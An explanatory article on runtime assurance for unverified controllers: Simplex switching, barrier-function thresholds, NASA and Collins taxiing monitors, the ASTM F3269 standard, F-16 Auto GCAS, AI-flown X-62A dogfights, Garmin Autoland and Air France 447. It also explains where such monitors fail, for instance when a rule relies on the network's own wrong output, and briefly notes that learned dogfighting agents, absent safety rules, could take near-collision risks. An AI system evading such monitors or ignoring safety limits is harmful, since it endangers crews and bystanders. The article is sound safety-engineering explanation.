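Dirt on the camera lens had a less predictable effect. A dark patch did no harm in most parts of the image, but it could cause failure in a region near the horizon and another near the front wheel, perhaps because the network finds the centreline there. A monitor that shut the network down for any patch of a certain size would therefore cause many false alarms. He and colleagues instead had conventional software locate the patch, compare it with a map of the sensitive regions and calculate a risk score. The monitor responds only if the score remains high.

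Other rules include a waiting time. The monitor ignores an output outside the permitted range if it lasts less than two seconds, and raises an alarm if a heading error above 10° persists for more than ten seconds. At 5 m/s, the highest permitted speed, a heading error of 10° carries the aircraft sideways at about 0.9 m/s, so it could drift nearly 9 m before the alarm, enough to leave the runway if it had only 6 m to spare.

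After an alarm, the fallbacks range from dead reckoning (estimating position from speed and direction) to stopping and calling a remote operator.

In a follow-up paper, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann let the monitor choose between two networks before it turns to a conventional fallback. The first network is better overall, but dirt in certain places disables it. The second is less accurate but less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor selects it when dirt appears in one of those places. The table of rules also restricts operation to between 9 am and 2:30 pm, although He and Schumann report that performance falls after 2 pm.

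Switching to a second network gives weaker protection than switching to a verified fallback. The only evidence for the second network comes from simulated runs of about three minutes each. Several rules also use the active network's own output. One forbids the aircraft from pointing right for long when it is near the right edge, but if the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is on the centreline, the rule would still be satisfied as the aircraft left the runway. He and Schumann do not report how many runway departures the switching prevented.

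### The Simplex architecture

Both the Collins and NASA systems follow the Simplex architecture, a general design for running an unverified controller safely. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the term to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and to Sha's 2001 paper on "using simplicity to control complexity". An advanced controller normally operates the machine and performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. A baseline controller serves as a verified fallback. A decision module chooses which controller's commands reach the motors, brakes or steering.

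In each control step, the decision module goes through the same sequence:

1. It reads the machine's current state, such as its position and speed.
2. It works out every state the machine could reach before the next opportunity to switch, if the advanced controller gave the worst possible command.
3. If the baseline controller could keep the machine safe from all of those states, the advanced controller stays in charge.
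4. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over immediately.

The module cannot wait until the machine breaks a safety limit, because by then braking may be too late. It needs a description of the recoverable region, which engineers usually express as a mathematical function.

Let *x* be the state of the machine. A barrier function *h*(*x*) is non-negative only in states within the safety limits, and once it is non-negative, it stays non-negative under the baseline controller. The baseline controller can therefore keep the machine within the safety limits indefinitely from any state with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0.

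Engineers can also build a barrier function from a Lyapunov function *V*(*x*), which behaves like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. *V*(*x*) is zero at a resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreases while the baseline controller is running. If every state with *V*(*x*) ≤ *c* lies within the safety limits, then *h*(*x*) = *c* − *V*(*x*) is a barrier function.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe. A particular barrier function may cover only part of this region, in which case the decision module switches to the fallback earlier than it needs to. This reduces performance but not safety.

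The decision module therefore switches to the baseline controller if one more control step under the advanced controller could take the machine out of the recoverable region. A machine that starts inside the region stays there, because at each step either the advanced controller cannot take it out or the baseline controller takes over. This holds regardless of how the advanced controller works, so it applies equally to a neural network, a badly written program or a network with corrupted memory, provided that its commands reach the machine only through the decision module.

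### How far before the limit control must pass

Suppose that a vehicle is approaching a limit it must not cross, such as the end of a taxiway. It is a distance *d* from the limit and travels at speed *v*. The baseline controller brakes at a rate *b*, so it needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop. The barrier function is the distance left over:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*.

During braking, *d* and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so *h* stays constant. If *h* is zero or positive when braking begins, the vehicle stops before the limit.

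The switch does not take effect at once. Let *τ* be the longest possible delay between a check that still allows the advanced controller to continue and the start of braking. It includes the interval between checks, the computing time and the response of the brakes. In the worst case, the advanced controller accelerates at its maximum rate *a* throughout this delay. The vehicle then travels *vτ* + *aτ*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *aτ*. To be able to stop afterwards, it must switch as soon as

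*d* < *vτ* + *aτ*²/2 + (*v* + *aτ*)²/2*b*.

At 10 m/s, with a worst-case acceleration of 1 m/s², braking at 2 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 s, the three terms are 5.0, 0.1 and 27.6 m, so the switch must come about 33 m before the limit. A delay of 1 s increases this to about 41 m.

| Speed | No delay | Delay of 0.5 s | Delay of 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 6.3 m | 10.2 m | 14.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 25.0 m | 32.7 m | 40.8 m |
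| 20 m/s | 100.0 m | 115.2 m | 130.8 m |

A one-second delay adds almost 16 m at 10 m/s. The vehicle travels 10.5 m during the delay, then needs 5.3 m more to brake because it has sped up to 11 m/s. He and Schumann's monitor reads its signals once per second, so a vehicle with the same checking rate would need the distances in the last column even if its brakes responded instantly.

The decision module recalculates its threshold at every check, whereas a crew receives a fixed V1 before takeoff. The module can therefore account for the current speed, and for a wet surface if it can detect one.

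### Returning control without switching back and forth

A fault in a learned controller may be temporary. For example, the sun may move behind a cloud, so that the next image looks normal and the network could steer again. But if the decision module used the same threshold to take control from the network and to give it back, control could switch back and forth several times within a few seconds.

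This happens in the example above if the monitor checks every half second and the brakes respond instantly. At 10 m/s and 32.6 m from the limit, the vehicle is just inside the threshold of 32.7 m, so the baseline controller brakes. Half a second later, the vehicle is 27.9 m away and moving at 9 m/s. The threshold at that speed is 27.2 m, so the advanced controller regains control. If it accelerates, the vehicle is 23.2 m away and moving at 9.5 m/s after another half second. The threshold is now 29.9 m, so the baseline controller takes over and brakes again, the third handover in one second.

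The vehicle can still stop in time because the module keeps it in the recoverable region. But repeated switching can jerk the steering or excite vibrations that the model leaves out. Engineers prevent repeated switching with hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. For example, the vehicle might switch to braking at 33 m but return control only if it is at least 10 m outside the current threshold.

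Another method is to return control only after the learned controller has proposed safe commands for a set period. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues require 25 consecutive control periods, or 1.25 seconds at their rate of 20 per second. The approach of He and Schumann directly limits how often the system may switch between the same two components. They also propose phasing the old controller out gradually to avoid a jolt, though a slow transition would use up some of the time available in an emergency.

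### Black-Box Simplex and Neural Simplex

The original design requires a baseline controller that engineers have proved safe in advance, which may not be possible for complicated machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking each plan while the machine operates. The advanced controller proposes one command, and the baseline controller, which may itself be a neural network, adds a series of commands that should bring the machine to safety. The decision module simulates this combined plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the module continues with the last plan that passed.

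A plan must end with a command that the machine can safely repeat forever. A car can stay stopped at the roadside, for example, and a group of fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop, can fly in separate circles while a person works out what to do.

In the earlier example, the ordinary rule takes control from the advanced controller at 32.7 m because that controller might accelerate. Black-Box Simplex instead checks the command that the controller proposes. If the command is to hold 10 m/s for the next half second, the plan needs 30 m (5 m at constant speed and 25 m of braking), so the module would accept it at 31 m. It would reject a command to accelerate from the same point. The advanced controller keeps control for longer, but the computer must complete a simulation in every step.

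Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe if it starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. A module that rejected every new plan would satisfy this theorem, so they also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a way to safety, the baseline controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module always accepts that plan. In a simulation of F-16 fighters with imperfect neural controllers, two aircraft collided without the architecture, while 15 aircraft using it crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 ft (457 m) apart.

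In the original Simplex design, the baseline controller remains in charge once it has taken over. Neural Simplex returns control to the neural network when this is safe, and uses the events that led to the takeover to retrain the network during operation. Its developers tested it in case studies of a ground rover among obstacles and an artificial pancreas.

Retraining does not weaken the safety argument, because the decision module does not rely on the network. It should make takeovers rarer, but retraining on a few unusual events could make the network worse in ordinary conditions. The two variants solve different problems, and a designer could combine them.

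### A machine-checked proof

Engineers can make mistakes in safety proofs, particularly about delays. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, therefore proved the Simplex argument in a theorem prover, a program that checks every logical step. The NASA team left the advanced controller unspecified, so the general result also holds for a neural network. To apply it, an engineer must prove three statements about the particular machine:

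- At the start, the machine is safe and meets either the monitor's condition or the condition for a successful handover.
- From any safe state, the advanced controller cannot make the machine unsafe before the next check, and leaves it in a state that meets one of those two conditions.
- From any state that meets the handover condition, the baseline controller keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs.

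For the vehicle approaching a limit, "safe" means it has not crossed the limit, the monitor's condition is the 33 m rule, and the handover condition is *d* ≥ *v*²/2*b*. If the baseline controller is to return control, the engineer must also prove that it does so only in states where the monitor would allow the advanced controller to operate.

The NASA team applied the method to three drone examples. In one, a drone must stay inside a circular airspace. A learned controller may fly it in the inner part, and if the drone strays into the surrounding ring, the baseline controller turns it towards the centre. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance flown between checks plus the diameter of the widest turn. If the drone flies at up to 10 m/s in each of two perpendicular directions, turns at 0.2 radians (11°) per second and is checked once per second, the ring must be about 156 m wide.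 The inner radius must also exceed 200 m so that the turning drone can line up with the centre. At these minimum dimensions, the learned controller could use less than a third of the total area.

In another example, one drone follows another and must keep a minimum distance. While working on the proof, the designers found that they had to add an upper limit on the time between checks. But the spacing formula printed in the paper does not fit the situation it describes. For a closing speed of 10 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² and one second between checks, it gives 24 m beyond the minimum distance. The follower could close 10 m before the next check and another 25 m while braking, so it needs 35 m. Either the formula contains a misprint or the proof uses an assumption that the paper does not state. A real drone using the printed formula would switch too late, even though a computer had checked the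 general theorem.

### What the ASTM standard asks for

A manufacturer that wants to fly such a system must also convince a regulator. The standards organisation ASTM describes an accepted form of run-time assurance in F3269, which it wrote mainly for drones. The active edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), replaced one from 2017. It calls the unverified part the complex function and the fallback the recovery function, and a person may take either role.

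The standard adds an input manager to the basic Simplex design. It checks data from unverified sources before the safety monitor or the recovery function uses them, for example by testing whether independent measurements fit a known model of the aircraft's behaviour. This guards against a faulty sensor that gives wrong data to both the monitor and the learned controller.

ASTM also distinguishes the predefined bounds from the trigger threshold. The bounds are the limits of safe operation, and if the aircraft crosses them, the assurance system has failed. The monitor switches earlier, at the trigger threshold. In the vehicle example, the end of the taxiway is the bound and 33 m is the trigger threshold. ASTM doesn't set the threshold's value; the designer derives it from the bounds, and it can change during operation.

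Nagarajan and colleagues, members of the group that revised the standard, explained two of its requirements while the second edition was still a draft. First, the monitor, switch and recovery function need the level of assurance that the complex function's job requires. If failure at that job could be catastrophic, all three need the strictest level. Second, the designer must show that wherever the complex function may operate, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid operation. For instance, a taxiing aircraft that has lost GPS on a snow-covered runway has only its inertial monitor left, and would have to stop before its inertial estimate drifted too far.

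In return, the manufacturer can use software that it could not certify by traditional means, and can update it with fewer changes to the approval. Engineers verify the components around the network instead of the network itself. Cofer asks whether they can always find monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, since braking is simple and GPS gives an independent position. A network that recognises pedestrians is harder to monitor, because a simple program that could reliably check its answers could replace it.

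### Tests on real vehicles

Musau and colleagues tried Simplex on a one-tenth-scale racing car. They trained several controllers on an empty track, some by imitating another controller and some by trial and error, and then added obstacles. In every control period, the software calculated a set of boxes containing every position the car could reach within a short time if it held its current command. If any box touched an obstacle or a wall, a safety controller took over. The calculation produces a rough answer quickly and refines it while time remains, so it can always finish before the deadline. The team reports that the system steered the car safely past obstacles that were absent during training.

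Collins and Boeing moved from taxiing to flight. In the collision-avoidance demonstration that Cofer described in 2023, a neural network planned a path around another aircraft while a conventional planner prepared an alternative. The run-time assurance software predicted both paths and the other aircraft's movement, then selected a plan. The team tried different encounter angles, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites the resulting paper, whose title calls the work a flight test.

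A separate mathematical analysis showed why a collision-avoidance network needed a fallback. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

*HALO* (2025) describes a fault-handling system on a much faster vehicle, a full-scale driverless racing car in the Indy Autonomous Challenge, where cars can exceed 170 mph (76 m/s). At 76 m/s, a car travels 7.6 m during a delay of a tenth of a second. The system's developers analysed how the perception, planning, control and communication software could fail, and how serious each failure would be.

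### When the guarantee no longer holds

The Simplex argument depends on accurate information and an accurate model. An error in the estimated state alone can invalidate it. Suppose the vehicle in the earlier example has an estimated distance of 32.7 m to the limit but is really 5 m closer. It switches at the specified point and still crosses the limit at about 4.5 m/s. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 5 m, they can make the vehicle switch at 38 m instead, but they may not know the maximum error for a camera with a dirty lens.

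The model may also leave out the fault. If a wet surface reduces braking from 2.0 to 1.5 m/s², the vehicle that switches at 32.7 m crosses the limit at about 5.3 m/s, roughly half its original speed. Musau and colleagues use a simple model of the car's motion that is typically accurate below 5 m/s, and they assume a known track and stationary obstacles. Their guarantee would not cover a faster car that skids. Mehmood and colleagues also need an accurate model for their simulations, although they note that conventional control theory requires one too.

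A fault that also disables the fallback is harder to guard against. If a hydraulic leak disables a vehicle's brakes, the recoverable region shrinks at once, and a vehicle that was well inside it a moment earlier may already be outside it. Engineers can calculate a separate region for each fault, but the monitor must then identify the fault before it can apply the right one. The UPS crew at Louisville faced a similar problem, because V1 was calculated for an otherwise intact aircraft. In some driving tests, even an undamaged fallback was too weak for the situations in which it took over.

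A system can also obey every safety limit and still fail at its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that Simplex-type filters mainly prevent collisions and keep the vehicle on the road. They do not check whether the vehicle can still reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget after a command. The paper's framework applies the same kind of test to these goals, checking before each high-level command whether the vehicle could still complete its mission afterwards.

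## Aircraft that take control from their pilot at the last safe moment

The unverified controller in a Simplex design can also be a person. In the F-16 fighter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) monitors the flight path while the pilot flies. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the program takes control, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) therefore classes Auto GCAS as run-time assurance, although neither the pilot nor the program is a learned controller.

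The sudden fault here is in the pilot, who can black out during hard manoeuvres or lose track of which way is up in cloud or darkness, and then fly a working aircraft into the ground. According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012), such crashes caused a quarter of the US Air Force's fighter losses over forty years and killed more of its fighter pilots than any other type of accident.

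*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a near-crash in which an instructor shouted over the radio for the pilot of another F-16 to recover. On the instructor's third call, when the pilot's aircraft was at 9,000 ft (2,743 m), Auto GCAS took over, rolled it level and pulled it up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 ft (914 m) above the ground.

### Why warnings failed

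The Air Force first tried warning the pilot. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to notice it, understand it and manoeuvre, so it often sounds when the pilot already has the situation under control. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reports that pilots quickly learned to ignore these warnings or switched the system off. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. Griffin and colleagues add that extra training did not prevent the crashes either, and that experienced pilots were no safer than others.

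An automatic recovery does not have to allow time for the pilot to react, so the computer can wait longer before it acts. By then, most pilots who are awake and oriented have already pulled up, so the computer does not need to check whether the pilot is conscious.

### From a terrain map to a recovery

The first version, in the mid-1980s, used a radar altimeter, which measured the height above the ground directly below but could not detect a hill ahead. In 1992 the developers replaced it with a digital map of terrain heights. As Griffin and colleagues describe it, the program now repeats four steps throughout the flight:

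1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately. The recovery is always the same: roll until the wings are level, then pull up at 5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity.
2. It uses the aircraft's GPS position and heading to select the part of the map that matters. This is usually a fan-shaped area ahead, which bends into a turn. In a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could pull out in any direction.
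3. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which produces a side view of the terrain.
4. It lays the predicted recovery path over this side view. If the path touches the terrain at any point, the recovery begins.

The program checks whether the aircraft would clear the terrain if it began a recovery at that moment. A pilot can therefore dive straight at a mountain without triggering it, as long as there is still room to recover. In the terms of the Simplex design, the program checks whether the aircraft is still in the recoverable region.

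During the recovery, the computer can cancel the pilot's inputs, which matters if an unconscious pilot has slumped against the stick. The software that commands the manoeuvre must meet the certification standard for flight-critical equipment and run on redundant computers. The map and the prediction may run on ordinary computers, so monitors check that both are working properly before allowing a recovery. Two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the aircraft nears the trigger point and meet when the system is about to act.

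### Preventing the crash comes third

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the designers' three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. The first forbids the system from exceeding the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endangering either. The second requires it to leave the pilot free to fly at low level, use weapons and fly in close formation.

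A higher requirement overrides a lower one. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, the system does nothing if it cannot tell whether a recovery would make matters safer. It makes sense not to rank crash prevention first, because an F-16 spends nearly all of its time in no danger of hitting the ground, and a sudden 5 g climb in close formation could itself cause a collision. Pilots can also switch Auto GCAS off, and if it often interfered, they would soon do so and lose its protection.

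### How long the computer can wait

The Air Force set the threshold by measuring when pilots themselves would act. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the flight tests. Pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and began to recover when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated how anxious they had been at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

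These tests gave the engineers what they call the nuisance budget, an interval that starts when pilots would no longer consider a takeover premature and ends when a maximum-performance recovery would only just clear the ground. Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot who worked on the system, told Aviation Today (2018) that an alert pilot would have acted by 1.5 seconds.

Suppose that an F-16 is diving at 30° and 200 m/s (389 knots) over flat ground, with its wings steeply banked. It loses 100 m of height every second. Rolling level takes 1.5 seconds and costs 150 m. During the pull-up, about 1 g of the 5 g offsets gravity, which leaves 4 g, or 39 m/s², to bend the path upwards. At a constant speed *v*, an acceleration *a* and a dive angle *γ*, the aircraft loses a further

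height = *v*²(1 − cos *γ*)/*a* ≈ 137 m.

The recovery therefore needs 287 m. If the engineers add a 50 m buffer, the computer acts at 337 m, half a second before the last possible moment. With a nuisance budget of 1.5 seconds, an alert pilot would have acted at 437 m, one second before the computer. The table repeats the calculation for faster and steeper dives.

| Speed and dive angle | Alert pilot acts | Computer acts | Last possible moment |
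|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s, 30° | 437 m | 337 m | 287 m |
| 250 m/s, 30° | 588 m | 451 m | 401 m |
| 200 m/s, 60° | 1,029 m | 819 m | 769 m |
| 250 m/s, 60° | 1,446 m | 1,171 m | 1,121 m |

No fixed height would suit all four dives. A threshold of 500 m would interrupt the pilot too early in the first and come far too late in the last two. Earlier attempts to define a nuisance had used height above the ground, and Lyons and colleagues regard using time instead as new. They also found that the same limit in seconds applies to every type of aircraft, because each aircraft's predicted recovery already includes its agility.

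The buffer has to cover every error in the calculation. If the roll in the first dive takes 2 seconds instead of 1.5, the aircraft descends an extra 50 m and uses up the whole buffer. If the map also shows the ground 20 m too low, the aircraft crashes. A buffer of 150 m would cover both errors, but the computer would then act at the same moment as an alert pilot, and it would take control unnecessarily from any pilot who waited slightly longer than usual. Engineers can avoid this trade-off only by predicting the recovery more accurately. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that since 2010 engineers have adjusted the predictions and the altitude buffers to protect pilots in more situations with fewer nuisance activations.

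Lyons and colleagues interviewed fifteen test pilots about what had made them trust the system. The most important factor was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked its recovery maneuver because they had learned to fly the same one. They knew the system well, so squadron pilots might have answered differently. The researchers also warned that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively because they count on being rescued, and could use the arrowheads to judge how much lower they can go.

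### Twelve pilots saved

The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on its Block 40 and 50 F-16s in September 2014. It saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, while two others died in crashes of this kind that November and December, when installation had barely started. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since then. An earlier AFRL count was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the most recent save in July 2020.

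Calling an intervention a rescue requires a judgement about what would have happened without it. That judgement is fairly safe because the system acts so late that an alert pilot would normally have acted already. But a count of rescues doesn't measure how often the system pulled up unnecessarily or failed to act when it should have.

AFRL states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes into terrain, a figure that comes from comparing the design with past accidents. Griffin and colleagues claim that the flight-tested version would have prevented all of these accidents, but they count only those with the landing gear up. With the gear down, the aircraft is usually meant to approach the ground, and a computer cannot easily tell a bad landing from a good one. Another limitation is that terrain maps do not show newly built masts.

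According to AFRL, the system moved to the F-35 in 2019. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that an F-22 pilot became disoriented in cloud over Alaska in June 2020 and that a version of the system probably prevented a crash. Older F-16s were harder to equip because their analogue flight computers had no software to modify. The engineers put digital processors in spare slots and added the recovery commands to the signals from the pilot's stick and pedals, leaving the original circuits untouched.

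An F-16 has so much thrust for its weight that one recovery manoeuvre is enough, but a heavy aircraft may be unable to climb over a mountain ahead and have to turn away. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, a thesis from the Air Force Institute of Technology, therefore set out to compare sets of three and five escape paths on a Learjet. With several paths, the computer can wait to take control until the last safe one is about to become unusable.

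Unnecessary interventions are also harder to avoid in civil flying, where aircraft spend more time near airports. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* tested a version that NASA developed. It prevented 98.5% of the collisions in more than 60,000 simulated situations. On recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, however, it would have intervened unnecessarily in over 30% of them, mostly around airports. An airline could not use a system that intervened unnecessarily so often. Boeing told Aviation Today in 2018 that it saw no safety benefit in automatic recovery and preferred to leave the pilot in full control, and Airbus was not pursuing it either.

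### Learned agents in a real dogfight

Auto GCAS began in the 1980s, when engineers wanted to test an automated attack system on an F-16 and needed something to keep the aircraft from flying into the ground. Forty years later, the US Air Force and DARPA faced the same problem when they let learned controllers, which they call AI agents, fly close combat manoeuvres in a real fighter.

The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA (2023) reports that it was flown by agents developed by EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Flight tests took place in December 2022 and April 2023. In September 2023 the X-62A flew for two weeks against an F-16 with a human pilot, according to *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024).

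Earlier agents had beaten human pilots five times out of five in a simulator, but nobody had yet trained them to follow safety rules. These include the limits that protect the airframe and the pilot's body, the rules for combat training, and the zones in which a pilot may use weapons. An agent that ignores them has an unfair advantage because it can risk near-collisions that no human would accept in training. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team added fail-safes for the real flights, and DARPA states in a video about its own programme that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

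Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent through a control that did not depend on it, but they never had to during the dogfights. Edwards Air Force Base says that test programmes had previously prohibited machine learning in flight partly because they lacked such a control. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports 21 test flights in all.

No disengagements in 21 flights is a good result for a first trial, but 21 flights is a small sample. Even if the true rate were 13% per flight, a trial of 21 flights would have none about one time in twenty.

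The safety pilots also had very little time in the closest passes. AVweb describes passes at 1,200 mph (536 m/s) with the aircraft less than half a mile (805 m) apart. If that was their head-on closing speed, aircraft half a mile apart would have met in 1.5 seconds. A pilot could stop an agent that was gradually becoming reckless, but could hardly stop one that turned the wrong way in the last second.

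Software can respond faster. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes work on control barrier functions for the same aircraft. These use the barrier function *h* from the taxiing example, which falls to zero at the edge of the safe region. Instead of switching to another controller near that edge, they leave the agent in charge and change its command by the smallest amount that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

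where *α* is a constant that the designer chooses. The closer the aircraft comes to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it.

Suppose that *h* is the height above a minimum altitude and *α* is 0.2 per second. At 500 m above the minimum, the agent may descend at up to 100 m/s, and at 100 m at only 20 m/s. This limit would begin to constrain an aircraft in the 30° dive from the earlier example at 500 m, whereas Auto GCAS would not intervene until 337 m, when it would take over completely. An early, gentle correction would annoy a human pilot in combat training, who might then switch the system off. A learned agent would not do this, so designers can use a wider margin, although it makes the aircraft less agile.

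### Garmin Autoland and the crew that let it land

Garmin Autoland, made for small civil aircraft, takes over for the rest of the flight, choosing an airport, flying there and landing. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can engage by itself when the pilot does not respond. Auto GCAS acts seconds before a predicted crash and returns control almost at once, the reverse of what happened on Air France flight 447, where an autopilot handed control to a crew that was not ready for it. Autoland usually has many minutes, so it can give the pilot time to respond before it takes over. However, it must detect whether the pilot is still able to fly, which is difficult. Auto GCAS does not depend on this.

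Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, according to McMillin's *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*. King Air Magazine reports that Garmin confirmed this was the first such use. A Beechcraft King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers when its cabin suddenly lost pressure as it climbed through 23,000 ft (7,010 m). The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically because the cabin air had become too thin, and it landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that neither pilot was incapacitated.

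The crew could have flown the aircraft themselves. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that their employer, Buffalo River Aviation, called leaving Autoland engaged "conservative judgment". In a statement quoted by The Air Current, the company cited the complexity of the situation, the crew's wish to keep every available tool and "minimize additional variables", and the captain's authority to depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires. This is the operator's account of its own pilots.

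The Air Current comments that Garmin and the FAA did not quite have this use in mind when they certified the system. The difference matters because regulators can accept a less reliable system when the alternative is probably a crash. Suppose that an automatic landing fails once in 1,000 emergencies. That would be much safer than leaving the landing to a passenger beside an unconscious pilot, but a hundred times more likely to fail than leaving it to two healthy pilots who would fail once in 100,000 such landings.

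After a loss of cabin pressure, pilots cannot be sure they are fit to fly, because lack of oxygen impairs their judgement, including their judgement of their own condition. Pilots who are unsure whether they put their masks on in time have a reason to leave the computer in control, even if they feel well.

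## Air France 447: an autopilot returns control to an unprepared crew

Auto GCAS and Autoland take control from pilots, whereas airliner autopilots often disconnect when they lose the measurements they need, leaving the crew to fly. On Air France flight 447, this handover worked as its designers intended, but within a minute the pilots had stalled an aircraft whose only fault was in its speed readings. The autopilot was conventional software, not a learned controller.

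The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 and fell into the Atlantic early the next morning, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers took almost two years to recover the flight recorders. France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012.

### From iced sensors to a stall

The A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes in which the pressure rises as the aircraft flies faster. At 35,000 ft (10,668 m), ice crystals probably blocked all three. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

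The flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds and discard any reading that differs too much from the other two. This protects against one bad probe but not against ice in all of them, so a separate check looks for a drop of more than 30 knots in one second. When that check detected such a drop, the computers changed the control law, the set of rules that turns stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Normal law prevents pilots from pitching or banking too steeply and from stalling the aircraft. The computers switched to an alternate law that did not prevent stalls and changed how the aircraft responded in roll.

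| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Autopilot disconnects; alternate law replaces normal law |
| 5–8 s | Stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
| 11 s | Left-seat copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | Left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 s | Continuous stall warning begins at about 37,500 ft |
| 97 s | Captain returns; aircraft is falling at about 10,000 ft per minute |
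| 263 s | Recording ends |

The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. As the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The copilot in the right-hand seat, who was flying, corrected with large stick movements and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 ft per minute.

At that height an airliner can climb so fast only by using up its speed. If thrust exactly balances drag, an aircraft that starts at speed *v*₀ and climbs a height *h* is left with

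*v*² = *v*₀² − 2*gh*.

Flight 447 was flying at about 243 m/s when it climbed roughly 3,000 ft (914 m). Exchanging speed for that much height would leave about 203 m/s. At the lower speed and in the thinner air, a wing at the same angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) produces nearly 40% less lift. The wing must then have a larger angle of attack to hold the aircraft up, and beyond a certain angle it stalls. The aircraft actually lost more speed than this, because its engines were producing too little thrust even for level flight.

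The left-seat copilot noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying several times to descend. The nose came down a little, but the aircraft kept climbing. When the continuous stall warning began, the pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled back on the stick, although recovery required pushing it forward.

The warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the aircraft was still stalled. The computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed is below 60 knots, and the warning cannot sound without those readings. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice he then wrongly pulled the nose up, which silenced it.

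BEA gives no exact last moment for a recovery. Nine seconds into the continuous warning, or 55 seconds after the disconnection, lowering the nose would still have worked. By the time the captain returned, at 97 seconds, it was almost certainly too late. The crew therefore had somewhere between one minute and a minute and a half to recover. The climb created this deadline, not the iced probes alone, whereas in the earlier example of the car without a camera the deadline follows from the fault.

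### What the automation could have done instead

The computers detected the fault within about a second. Disconnecting the autopilot was defensible, because automation that keeps using wrong speeds can be dangerous. BEA studied 13 earlier events in which A330s and A340s lost reliable speeds in cruise. In two, the automatic thrust control stayed on and fan speeds varied between 48% and 100%. In two others, crews re-engaged an autopilot while two speed readings agreed but were both wrong. In December 2010 EASA told crews to wait until the speeds had been credible for 30 seconds before re-engaging the autopilot, because it could otherwise pitch the aircraft up or down uncontrollably.

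Nothing in the handover checked whether the pilots understood what had failed. The computers had detected inconsistent airspeed readings, but the cockpit screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. The pilots had to work out the cause from a rapidly changing list of messages while one of them struggled to control the aircraft.

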